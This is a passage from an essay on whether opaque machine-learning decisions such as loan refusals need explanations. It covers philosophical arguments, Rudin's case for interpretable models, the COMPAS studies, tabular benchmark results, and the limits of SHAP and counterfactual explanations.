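Suppose the lender's network never made a mistake about who would repay. Applicants would have no errors to contest, but many would still resent a refusal that came without reasons. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, who write about government agencies, treat adequate reasons as an important part of respecting people's agency. The argument from respect can be put like this:

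1. People are capable of understanding and weighing reasons, and to respect them is to treat them accordingly.
2. An official who imposes a burden on someone without adequate reasons does not treat them that way.
3. A prediction that no human can understand or explain does not supply an adequate reason.
4. An official who acts on such a prediction alone therefore fails to respect the person.

The third premise is open to doubt. The lender could tell an applicant, "Our network predicts that you will not repay, and nine in ten of its predictions are correct." That is a reason of a sort, and motor insurers give young drivers a similar one. A defender of the argument has to say what this reason lacks. The obvious answers are that the applicant cannot dispute the prediction and cannot tell how to get a better one, but if those are the only faults, the appeal to respect adds little to the arguments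 from error and self-advocacy.

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue instead that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, and that using an automated system sometimes violates them. These duties concern both what decision-makers know and how they act. On this view, the applicant's main complaint is about how the lender treated their case before deciding. A letter afterwards might reveal that the lender had failed to consider the case properly, but it could not make up for that failure.

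The political version of the argument is about power. The philosopher Seth Lazar holds that people who govern others must do so in ways the public can know about and challenge, and MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises the worry that opaque systems may make this impossible. On Lazar's view, a government that ran an excellent but inscrutable benefits system would still lack legitimacy, because citizens could not hold its power in check.

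Disclosing a system's purpose, targets and error rates might meet part of this demand. Buijsman thinks this would let citizens object to the system as a whole, but would do little to help someone challenge a single decision.

Karlan and Kugelberg also reject the public-reason version because, they argue, its supporters demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science. Central banks, for example, set interest rates using models that few borrowers could follow. But they also publish their reasons, and critics dispute those reasons in the newspapers. The example suggests that a good deal of technical opacity is acceptable in public decisions if someone gives reasons for them.

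### Judging the rule itself

Explanations can also help people other than the applicant. A regulator or journalist who learns which criteria a lender uses can ask whether they are good criteria. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, says that most research on explainable AI has this purpose, to let interested parties assess whether a decision is justified. The reasoning behind it has a hidden step, which Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, bring into the open:

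1. Outsiders should be able to judge whether the basis of a decision is defensible.
2. They cannot judge a rule that they cannot see.
3. Once they see the rule, their intuition tells them whether it makes sense.
4. An explanation of the rule therefore enables them to judge it.

Selbst and Barocas share the aim but find the third premise unsatisfactory. Organisations often value machine learning because it finds patterns that defy intuition. If a perfectly faithful explanation showed that the lender's network marks down people who apply after midnight, and the repayment records supported this, the regulator would know the rule but still couldn't say whether it was fair.

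Selbst and Barocas therefore want explanations of how the developers made the model as well as of the model itself. The regulator could ask why the lender included the time of application and what happened when the lender left it out. The hospital algorithm that ranked patients by future cost supports their view, since the fault was in what its developers chose to predict.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks that the demand for explanations defeats itself. An explanation is useful only to someone who can check whether the system relied on acceptable considerations, and that person must already know which considerations are acceptable. But anyone who knows this, Robbins argues, could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

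The last step of Robbins's argument is hasty. A lender may know that income, debts and past defaults are legitimate grounds for a decision and that skin colour is not, without knowing how much weight to give each legitimate ground. It can learn the weights from its records, as it does in the model with three weights, and check that nothing else affects the decision. Robbins's argument does show that explanations are of little use to people who have no standards to apply to them. An applicant who learns that their ratio of debt to income counted against them usually cannot tell whether it was high enough to justify refusal. This is also why Robbins would direct explanations to the person responsible for the decision.

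Robbins's positive proposal does not depend on the catch. Robbins argues that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, whoever or whatever makes it. A parent who sees a child hit her brother demands to know why, but does not demand a justification when the child starts dancing. Robbins therefore wants society to first work out which decisions require explanations, and then not use opaque systems for them. Robbins counts refusing a loan among these decisions, so the lender should use rules that people have written.

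Other decisions can go to opaque systems. Robbins mentions software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It identified cardiac arrests with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds sooner. Robbins argues that the software cannot do harm, since a caller whose case it misses is no worse off than without it. This is true only if the operators keep listening as carefully as before.

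### Whether a good track record is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. The philosopher Alex John London, one of the critics whom Buijsman discusses, draws a lesson from medicine's reliance on treatments like these:

1. Medical knowledge of causes is incomplete, so doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work.
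2. They are right to do so if careful trials show that the treatments do work.
3. An opaque AI system that has passed careful tests is in the same position.
4. If doctors prefer a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests.
5. Where knowledge of causes is lacking, doctors should therefore put accuracy ahead of explanation.

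Medical history also supports London, because treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. The theory was wrong, and it took clinical trials to show it. The first two premises of London's argument are hard to deny. The fourth loses its force if explainable systems don't have to be less accurate, and researchers dispute whether they do.

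Buijsman objects to the third. A pill acts on the patient directly, whereas an AI system usually advises a person who then decides, so the system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decision. In one experiment Buijsman describes, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Those who worked alone were right 55.5% of the time. Those who also saw advice from a system with 86% accuracy were right 53.9% of the time, because they usually kept their first answer when they disagreed with the system.

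People can also trust a system too much. When 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with AI help, those using an 85% accurate system did worse than those using a 75% accurate one. They also spent less time on the task, apparently because they left more of the work to the AI.

These results show that developers should test the system and its users together, but they do not by themselves show that explanations would help. Buijsman reports that standard explanations, such as lists of the inputs that mattered most, have made little or no difference in most studies. In a few experiments, explanations designed to make the system's answers easy to check did reduce overreliance. London could accept all of this. The comparison with aspirin still holds if a trial of a hospital's doctors and an opaque system together shows that the doctors make better decisions with the system than without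 it.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, makes a more general case against the requirement. Krishnan argues that people value interpretability as a means to other ends and should look for the best way of reaching each one. Buijsman's summary lists three:

- Users need justification for believing an output. Evidence that the system is reliable can provide this, just as it does for a thermometer.
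- Organisations need to avoid discrimination. They can detect it by comparing results across groups, and reduce it with techniques that do not require anyone to understand the model.
- Users need to reconcile the system's output with their own judgement when the two conflict. Krishnan suggests that knowing which features the system considered may be enough.

The hospital study supports the second point. The third is less convincing because lists of features failed to improve people's decisions in the experiments. A larger gap is that all three goals belong to the people who use the system. An applicant may instead want to know what to change before applying again, or what to dispute, and evidence that the system is reliable doesn't help with either.

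### The AI surgeon and the refused loan

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked readers on Twitter to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between two surgeons. One was a black box AI that could not explain how it worked but cured 90% of its patients, and the other was a human who cured 80%. He asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

Most of the arguments for explanation barely apply to this case. The patient chooses the surgeon freely, with no rule to satisfy and no refusal to appeal. If a hundred patients choose the AI, about ten will live who would otherwise have died, and it would be strange to forbid that choice out of respect for them. They can make an informed choice by comparing the two cure rates, the side effects and the evidence behind both. Few human surgeons could explain how they know where to cut, and few patients could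 follow the explanation. Hinton has made a similar point about perception. In his example, as the University of Toronto describes it, people and neural networks can both recognise a written number without being able to explain how.

The case poses a serious problem for Robbins, who holds that decisions that can cause harm require explanations and that opaque systems should not make such decisions. Surgery can cause harm, so taken literally this rules out the AI surgeon, and ten more patients in every hundred would die. Robbins has a reply, which is another surgical example. If the best surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient and a nurse asks why, "the best surgeon in the world did it" is no answer. A track record cannot explain a particular act, but it can be an excellent reason to choose that surgeon before the operation, and Hinton was asking which surgeon to choose.

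The dilemma also assumes away much of what makes real cases hard. Readers know the cure rates for certain, don't have to ask whether the AI's earlier patients resembled them, and all agree on what counts as success. If the AI cured more throat cancers by removing more voice boxes, a singer might reasonably prefer the human, and would need to know the reasons for the proposed operation before deciding.

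Bjerring and Busch raise a similar concern. They accept that doctors would have a provisional duty to follow AI systems that became more accurate than human practitioners, but argue that black-box medicine conflicts with the ideal of doctor and patient deliberating together. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. That case applies to Hinton's surgeon, which is an autonomous black box, and only its higher cure rate makes a ban hard to accept.

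Suppose the lender defends its network the same way, by saying that it predicts repayment correctly 90% of the time and loan officers only 80%. The surgeon and the patient both want a cure, but the lender wants to avoid losses and the applicant wants the loan, so what is better for one may not be better for the other. The applicant also did not choose the network and may have no other lender to go to.

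The lender's evidence is also worse than the surgeon's. A hospital finds out whether its patients recover, but a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so some of its mistakes never show up in its records. An applicant who knows the reason for the refusal can at least point out such a mistake.

### The charge of a double standard

A loan officer may sincerely say that she refused someone because of their debts when she was really put off by their accent. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque in such ways. They worry that people hold automated systems to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, condenses their argument into two premises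 and a conclusion:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, then it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. The concern is therefore a mistake.

Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, deny the second premise. They defend a double standard and identify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. Scale is one reason for a higher standard. A fault in the network affects every applicant it scores, whereas a prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants she handles, and her colleagues may not share her prejudice.

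Hill also rejects the second premise, arguing that AI systems and humans are opaque in very different ways. People have long experience of human vanity, fatigue and favouritism, and courts and offices have procedures for catching them. Nobody has comparable experience with the errors neural networks make, such as mistaking the moon for a traffic light.

The philosopher Uwe Peters denied the first premise in 2022. He agreed that people often lack insight into the causes of their decisions, but argued that giving a reason frequently changes what they do next. A loan officer who tells an applicant "I refused you because of a recent default" has a motive to treat later applicants the same way, because her colleagues may ask why if she approves someone else with a recent default. Giving the explanation therefore makes it more accurate. A post-hoc explanation of the network has no such effect,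 since the network goes on calculating as before.

This reply works best for people who expect others to hold them to their reasons, and is weaker for an official who never sees the same colleagues or applicants twice. A lender could also bind itself to an explanation of its network by promising to reverse any refusal that does not fit the stated reason. The commitment would then come from the lender's staff, which is consistent with Peters's point.

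*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) responds to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen's concern that users of opaque AI in science have no guarantee that it relied only on relevant features. Peters answers that human scientists offer no such guarantee either, because irrelevant features can influence them unconsciously, yet other people can have rational grounds for trusting them. Peters therefore does not conclude that trust always requires full transparency.

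The double-standard objection is weakest against Vredenburgh, whose argument applies to human bureaucracies as much as to algorithms. If officials are as opaque as neural networks, Vredenburgh can demand better explanations for the decisions of both.

### Which decisions call for reasons, and which for evidence

Under these arguments, many decisions require no explanation. Nobody has grounds for complaint if a program cannot justify a move in a board game. When a bank's software blocks a card because a payment looks fraudulent, the customer can confirm the payment and carry on, so what matters is how often the software is right. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving without Reasoners* (2025) adds that some decisions are too simple to need much explanation. If a video shows a driver passing a red light, a short description of what happened is enough.

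Evidence of reliability can be enough even when lives are at stake, if the person affected has a real choice and shares the goal that the tests measured. Aspirin meets these conditions, as does the surgeon on Hinton's assumptions. They are not met when a hospital uses an opaque model to decide which patients may have surgery at all, because those patients are in much the same position as the loan applicant.

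An organisation owes someone an explanation when it uses its power to impose a burden on them, or to withhold something important, and they cannot easily go elsewhere. The central cases are dismissals, welfare decisions, prison sentences and, in most modern economies, loans. In these cases, the arguments from self-advocacy and error both support giving an explanation, and evidence that a system is usually right doesn't settle whether it was wrong about a person who disputes its decision.

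Reasons alone are not enough in these cases either. The lender's two-condition rule gives every applicant a clear reason, but it might turn away thousands of people who would have repaid, and only error rates would reveal that. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations people want, and recommends judging them by their outcomes. That is a good argument for collecting evidence about outcomes, but an individual applicant can't act on it, so these decisions call for both reasons and that evidence.

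An organisation can sometimes provide both and still use an opaque system, if it uses the system for a different task. Buijsman describes a tool for doctors who suspect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool proposes possible diagnoses and suggests which tests would best reduce the uncertainty. The doctors then make the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the tool.

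Buijsman's other example is a health insurer whose AI system scores claims. The insurer pays high-scoring claims automatically, and staff check a sample of them. Employees assess all other claims without AI help and approve a sizeable share. Anyone refused can therefore ask a person for the reasons. The lender could do the same with its network, but it would have to keep the scores from its loan officers, because an officer who knew the network had not approved an application might look harder for a reason to refuse it.

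## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

London's case for opaque medical AI and Hinton's choice between two surgeons both assume that a system people can understand will make more mistakes. DARPA's 2016 call for research illustrated this belief with a chart in which accuracy falls as explainability rises. Rudin pointed out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the chart isn't based on data and its axes have no units. If the belief is false for loans, the lender could replace its network with a model applicants can understand without losing accuracy.

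### What the trade-off claim says

Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, make the claim exact. They score each model for its error on the data and for how hard it is to read, for instance by counting its rules. The price of interpretability at a level of difficulty ℓ is then the difference between two errors:

price(ℓ) = (lowest error of any model with difficulty at most ℓ) − (lowest error of any model)

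On a fixed set of records, limiting how hard a model can be to understand cannot raise the best achievable accuracy, because the limit only removes models from consideration. It can, however, leave that accuracy unchanged. People who deny that there is a trade-off mean that little or no accuracy is lost when models are kept simple enough for people to understand.

People who say that interpretable models need not be less accurate may be making either of two claims. The existence claim is that some interpretable model is about as accurate as the best opaque one. The search claim is that practitioners can find such a model with reasonable effort. The existence claim could be true and the search claim false, and an accurate interpretable lending model doesn't help loan applicants if nobody finds it.

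### Rudin's argument and the Rashomon set

Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her argument about high-stakes decisions runs roughly as follows:

1. When the inputs mean something on their own, as age and income do, simple and complex methods usually predict about equally well once analysts have prepared the data.
2. Analysts who can read a model can spot faults in the data and correct them, which often improves accuracy more than a change of method would.
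3. In high-stakes decisions, a flawed model costs more than the extra work of building an interpretable one.
4. Organisations should therefore use interpretable models for these decisions unless no such model performs as well.

Rudin bases the second premise on her experience predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from free-text repair tickets and cable records dating back to the 1890s. When the data was held fixed, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance much more by interpreting the results and reprocessing the data, and its most accurate models used only a few meaningful inputs.

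To explain why accurate simple models should exist in so many fields, Rudin appeals to the Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set as all the models in a collection F whose error is within a small margin θ of the best:

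R(θ) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(best) + θ }

Suppose the lender tries four models on 1,000 past borrowers. The network misclassifies 100 of them, a logistic regression 106, the two-condition rule 109, and an income-only rule 150. With a margin of one percentage point, the limit is 110 mistakes, so the first three models are in the set. With a margin of half a point, the limit is 105 and only the network qualifies. We can't decide mathematically whether the readable rule is "as accurate" as the network, because that depends on how much nine extra mistakes in a thousand matter.

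Models in the set can also disagree about individuals. If the network and the two-condition rule made their mistakes on entirely different people, they would give opposite answers for 209 of the 1,000 borrowers, and the outcome for those people would depend on which model the lender chose.

Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains at least one simple model. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately artificial example in which 1% of 100,000 models are in the set, and 526 of the 100,000 are simple and scattered at random among the rest. Each simple model has a 99% chance of being outside the set, but the chance that all 526 are outside it is only about 0.5%. If just 0.1% of the models were in the set, the chance that the 526 simple models included an accurate one would fall to about 41%. With 5,156 simple models, it would again be above 99%.

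Simple models resemble one another rather than being scattered at random, so they may all be inaccurate on the same task. If loan repayment depended on an intricate combination of thirty inputs, there might be many accurate models, all of them complicated. Semenova and colleagues prove that a large set of accurate models contains simple ones if small changes to a model change its error only slightly and every complex model has a simple one close to it. The result depends mostly on the second condition, which won't hold for every task.

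Nobody can measure the set that matters, either, because it depends on errors in future cases. But if several very different methods perform about equally well on the same data, the set is probably large. Semenova and colleagues therefore suggest running the standard methods first, which takes little effort, and using the results to judge whether a search for an interpretable model is likely to succeed.

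### COMPAS and the prediction of reoffending

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider it in sentencing. Its owner, Equivant, keeps the formula secret. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* reports that the core version relies on 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. It scores risk from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

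Rudin's group ran a program called CORELS on records from Broward County, Florida, to look for a short list of rules that would do the same job. It found this one:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
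- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list is as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data, with similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reached a similar result in 2018 with records from the same county. Their logistic regression, which used only each defendant's age and number of previous convictions, predicted rearrest correctly 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. They also recruited 400 people online, most with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and asked each to predict rearrest from short descriptions of 50 defendants. The participants were told after each prediction whether it was right, and they were right 62% of the time.

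Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and found similar accuracy: 64% for lay people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression given the same information as the people. But lay people did worse than the statistical tools on three other sets of cases. In one set, the task was to predict which defendants would be arrested for a violent crime, and only 11% were. COMPAS and the logistic regression were both right 89% of the time, and people who received no feedback were right 60%.

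Anyone could match the 89% by predicting that nobody would be arrested, so Lin and colleagues also tested how well each method ranked defendants by risk. In a dataset from a southwestern state, where the participants saw fifteen facts about each person, the half they considered riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison. The figure was 74% for an established risk checklist and 80% for the logistic regression. So lay people are not generally as good as the tools, but a formula that a statistician can read did at least as well in these comparisons.

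This is strong evidence that courts gain no accuracy from COMPAS's secrecy or its long questionnaire. The questionnaire may even reduce accuracy because, as Rudin notes, staff make typing errors when they enter the answers. If they had a 1% chance of mistyping each of the 130 answers, about 73% of questionnaires would contain at least one mistake.

COMPAS is weaker evidence about complex models, because it probably isn't one. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could read it if the company didn't choose to keep it secret. Dressel and Farid did try a more flexible kind of machine learning on the same records, and it was only 65% accurate. However, rearrest is hard to predict from the facts available, and no method in these studies was far more accurate than always predicting no arrest, which would be right in 52% of the original cases. When so much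 depends on chance, many different models reach the same low maximum accuracy, and a simple one can easily match the best.

### Credit records and other tables

In 2018 FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes on FICO's data.

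The winning entry was an additive model, which works out points for each input separately and adds them up. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) gives the general form, in which some terms may combine two inputs:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

If x₁ is income, f₁ is a curve that shows how many points the model gives each income, and the lender can print it. The curve can bend, so an extra thousand may change the score a lot at 15,000 and hardly at all at 90,000. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a popular model of this type.

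One contest cannot settle the general question. TabArena is a benchmark that rates prediction methods on 51 datasets in table form, like the lender's records, much as chess federations rate players. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains the benchmark's two main measures, Elo and improvability. A method that leads another by 400 Elo points should beat it about 91% of the time. Improvability is how much lower the best method's error on a dataset is than a given method's, as a percentage averaged over all the datasets.

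The table compares results from *TabArena* (2025) with results from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). LightGBM is a widely used opaque method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

| Method | Elo, June 2025 | Elo, October 2026 | Improvability, June 2025 | Improvability, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM (interpretable) | 1,292 | 1,254 | 14.4% | 20.6% |
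| LightGBM | 1,532 | 1,411 | 8.3% | 17.1% |
| Highest-rated method | 1,569 | 1,957 | 6.4% | 4.4% |

The gap between the interpretable model and the best opaque one has widened. In 2025 the top method led the EBM by 277 points, which implied that it would beat the EBM about 83% of the time. In 2026 the lead was 703 points, which implies about 98%. Small changes in the ratings mean little, because they depend partly on which methods take part, and the field had grown to 99 entries by 2026. But this change is too large to dismiss on those grounds, and the improvability figures also show the gap widening.

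A new kind of opaque model overtook all the others, including LightGBM. The EBM did not get worse, and LightGBM's lead over it shrank from 240 points to 156. Developers pretrain the new models on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. The lender would give such a model its past borrowers' records together with a new application. The model would make a prediction immediately, without adjusting its weights to the lender's data, so nobody would produce a lending rule specific to this lender, even an unreadable one.

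These results have made part of Rudin's first premise outdated. Rudin, Chen and colleagues wrote in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that on tabular data it is often difficult even to beat logistic regression, and that neural networks generally have no advantage. In Cheng and colleagues' table, the best linear model scores 988 points, below a random forest (an older method that averages many decision trees) with default settings.

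Averages over 51 datasets don't determine how much accuracy an interpretable model loses on any one of them, though. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a study of screening for heart disease, reports a score of 0.8430 for the EBM and 0.8440 for the best pretrained model. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. The EBM took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, while the pretrained model took more than nineteen minutes.

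*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a case where an interpretable additive model was less accurate than a black box. Given one person who had the outcome and one who did not, the black box ranked them correctly 91.7% of the time and the additive model 90.0%. A hospital might accept that difference to get a model its doctors can check, depending on how the mistakes would affect patients.

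Benchmarks also test models mostly on cases that resemble the training cases, whereas a lender's applicants change from year to year. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, removed whole regions of cases from 40 datasets, trained models on the rest, and tested them on the missing regions. Their additive model lost significantly less accuracy than LightGBM did. They did not run this test on the pretrained models, and their model is less readable than the word "additive" suggests. It includes a term for every pair of inputs, so an application form with 20 questions would produce 190 pairs to explain.

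Benchmarks cannot test Rudin's second premise, because their datasets are fixed and nobody can read a model, notice a problem in the data, and start again. One such problem is target leakage, the subject of the heart disease study's title. It occurs when an input gives away the answer, as a question about heart medication might in a survey meant to detect undiagnosed heart disease. An opaque model that exploits the leak will score very well but perform poorly in practice. A doctor could see from an EBM's printed curves that medication accounted for most of the score.

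Some researchers are trying to make the pretrained models themselves easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes one that predicts by taking a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. Its accuracy across 55 datasets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the opaque model it was based on. A loan applicant could learn from it which past borrowers most influenced the decision, but not why those borrowers were treated as similar, because a neural network still computes the similarity.

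### What it costs to find one

The difficulty of the search depends on how simple the model has to be. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises this sum:

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take a modern laptop until the end of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most lists without checking them, and it solved the Broward County problem in under a minute, though larger problems remain hard. Rudin and colleagues concede that very small models almost always lose some accuracy, but they deny that this is true of interpretable models in general, since a model can be interpretable without being very small.

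Additive models are much easier to find. In the *TabArena* results, an EBM with default settings took about five seconds to train per thousand cases. Tuning the settings thoroughly took about 22 minutes per thousand cases, three times as long as for LightGBM but a fifth as long as for the top-rated neural network.

Practitioners cannot easily tell in advance which interpretable method to use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen of them on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a number, EBMs and a method that searches for short formulas usually performed best. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of the data did not reliably show which one would do best, so the lender would have to try several.

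Labour usually costs more than computing time. Someone has to decide what "interpretable" should mean for loan officers and applicants, choose meaningful inputs, and clean the records, and Rudin admits that many organisations employ nobody trained to do this. The work may still be worth paying for when a bad model could keep someone in prison. The search claim is therefore plausible for a large bank, which already has analysts, but less so for a small charity that buys its software ready-made.

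Rudin suggests two rules that policymakers could adopt. The stricter rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule fits the recent evidence better, because the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies so much from one dataset to another. A regulator who learned that the lender's network made 100 mistakes per thousand and an additive model 106 could ask whether avoiding six mistakes per thousand justified the opacity.

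### Images, language and agents

All of these comparisons use tables, in which each column means something by itself. A single pixel of a photograph doesn't, so a short rule about pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. Rudin's group has instead built neural networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head and throat, with typical examples from the training images. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were derived from. A birdwatcher can see which parts the network matched, but nobody can read the criteria it learned for deciding that two throats are alike.

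For language, there is not even a partial equivalent on this scale. *Position*, a 2026 paper on explainability research by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues including Rudin, still recommends interpretable models wherever they are feasible. But it accepts that large language models and other foundation models (large models that people adapt to many different tasks) "lack known interpretable-by-design formulations". Developers build general-purpose agents on such models, so the agents have the same problem.

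The Rashomon argument doesn't help with language models. Many of them may be equally good, but the argument also needs simple models that perform nearly as well as the complicated ones. Nobody knows of a readable set of rules that comes close to answering arbitrary questions in fluent English. The paper says only that none is known, so someone may still discover one.

Organisations can sometimes confine the opaque model to part of a task. The lender could have a language model read applicants' letters and fill in a form, then apply its two-condition rule to the form. Applicants could check the rule and correct the form. But if the language model recorded "I have never missed a payment until this year" as no missed payments, nobody could find the cause by reading its weights. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for models like this.

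## Whether explanations of opaque models can be trusted

The lender's engineers can explain an opaque model by using a feature attribution method such as SHAP, which scores each input's contribution, or by looking for counterfactuals. With a language model, they can also read the reasoning it writes out as it works. All three kinds of explanation can be accurate in what they cover and still mislead the person who receives them.

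### How SHAP divides up a refusal

SHAP, the attribution method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows a formula from game theory. The Shapley value divides a payout among the players who earned it together. In SHAP, as *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) explains, the inputs are the players and the prediction is the payout. The score for input i is

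φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S of inputs that does not include i, and n is the number of inputs. To find v(S), the method gives the inputs in S the applicant's values, gives the rest the values of some comparison case, and runs the model on the mixture. The second bracket is therefore the difference that the applicant's value of i makes once the inputs in S have already switched. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible switching orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up scores in this way, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties.

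With two inputs, every weight is ½. An applicant who earns 26,000 and defaulted eight months ago fails both conditions of the lender's rule. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0.

| Inputs that have the applicant's values | Compared with someone who meets both conditions | Compared with someone who earns enough but has a recent default |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 |
| Income only | 0 | 0 |
| Default only | 0 | 0 |
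| Both | 0 | 0 |
| Score for income | ½(0 − 1) + ½(0 − 0) = −½ | ½(0 − 0) + ½(0 − 0) = 0 |
| Score for default | ½(0 − 1) + ½(0 − 0) = −½ | ½(0 − 0) + ½(0 − 0) = 0 |

Fixing either problem alone would not get the applicant a loan, because the other condition would still fail. Yet an applicant who sees −½ for each input might expect a pay rise to get them halfway there. The second comparison gives 0 for both inputs, as if neither problem mattered. The arithmetic is correct in both columns. SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's result and the comparison's among the inputs, and that difference is zero when the lender would refuse both people.

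The scores therefore depend on the comparison someone chooses. SHAP usually averages over a reference dataset of many people. If half of them meet both conditions and the other half earn enough but have a recent default, the applicant's scores become −¼ each. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, show the same effect in an artificial dataset with two groups of people. They explained one person's result twice, first with only that person's group as the reference and then with everyone. The attribution moved almost completely from one input to the other, although the model and the person were the same.

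### Searching for the nearest approval

Counterfactual methods usually look for the smallest change that reverses the decision. For the applicant who fails both conditions, such a method would show that the lender would have approved the application if it had listed an income of 30,000 and no default in the past two years. That is more useful than attributing half the decision to each condition, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the altered application.

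But a network may have many true counterfactuals. Earning 4,000 more might reverse a refusal, and so might closing a credit card or moving to another street. Which of these is the smallest change depends on how the engineers measure closeness. When Bordt and colleagues applied a common type of opaque model to a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. For a typical person about whom two models agreed, fewer than half of the changes that reversed one model's decision also reversed the other's.

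A true counterfactual can also be bad advice. Huang and Grote (2026) note in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that these explanations often ignore connections between inputs. For example, an applicant may have to change jobs to earn 4,000 more, and the network may then score them lower because they have only just started the new job.

### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on eight models and four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed about the same prediction. In an example from Bordt and colleagues, four methods explained a model's prediction about one person, which was based on 12 inputs. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first input, while DiCE attributed the most to the ninth.

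Some of this disagreement is harmless. LIME estimates how the score changes among people much like the applicant, while SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group, so their results can differ without either being wrong. But an applicant who receives a list of "main factors" cannot tell which comparison produced it.

Bordt and colleagues also report a result that is harder to excuse. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for the same classifier trained on random labels. An explanation can evidently look sensible even when the model has learned nothing about cancer.

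*AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested attribution methods under various conditions and found no overall winner, so developers cannot solve the problem by always using the best one. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree more. This might keep a lender from sending two conflicting letters, but methods can also agree on a wrong explanation.

### Explanations from an opponent

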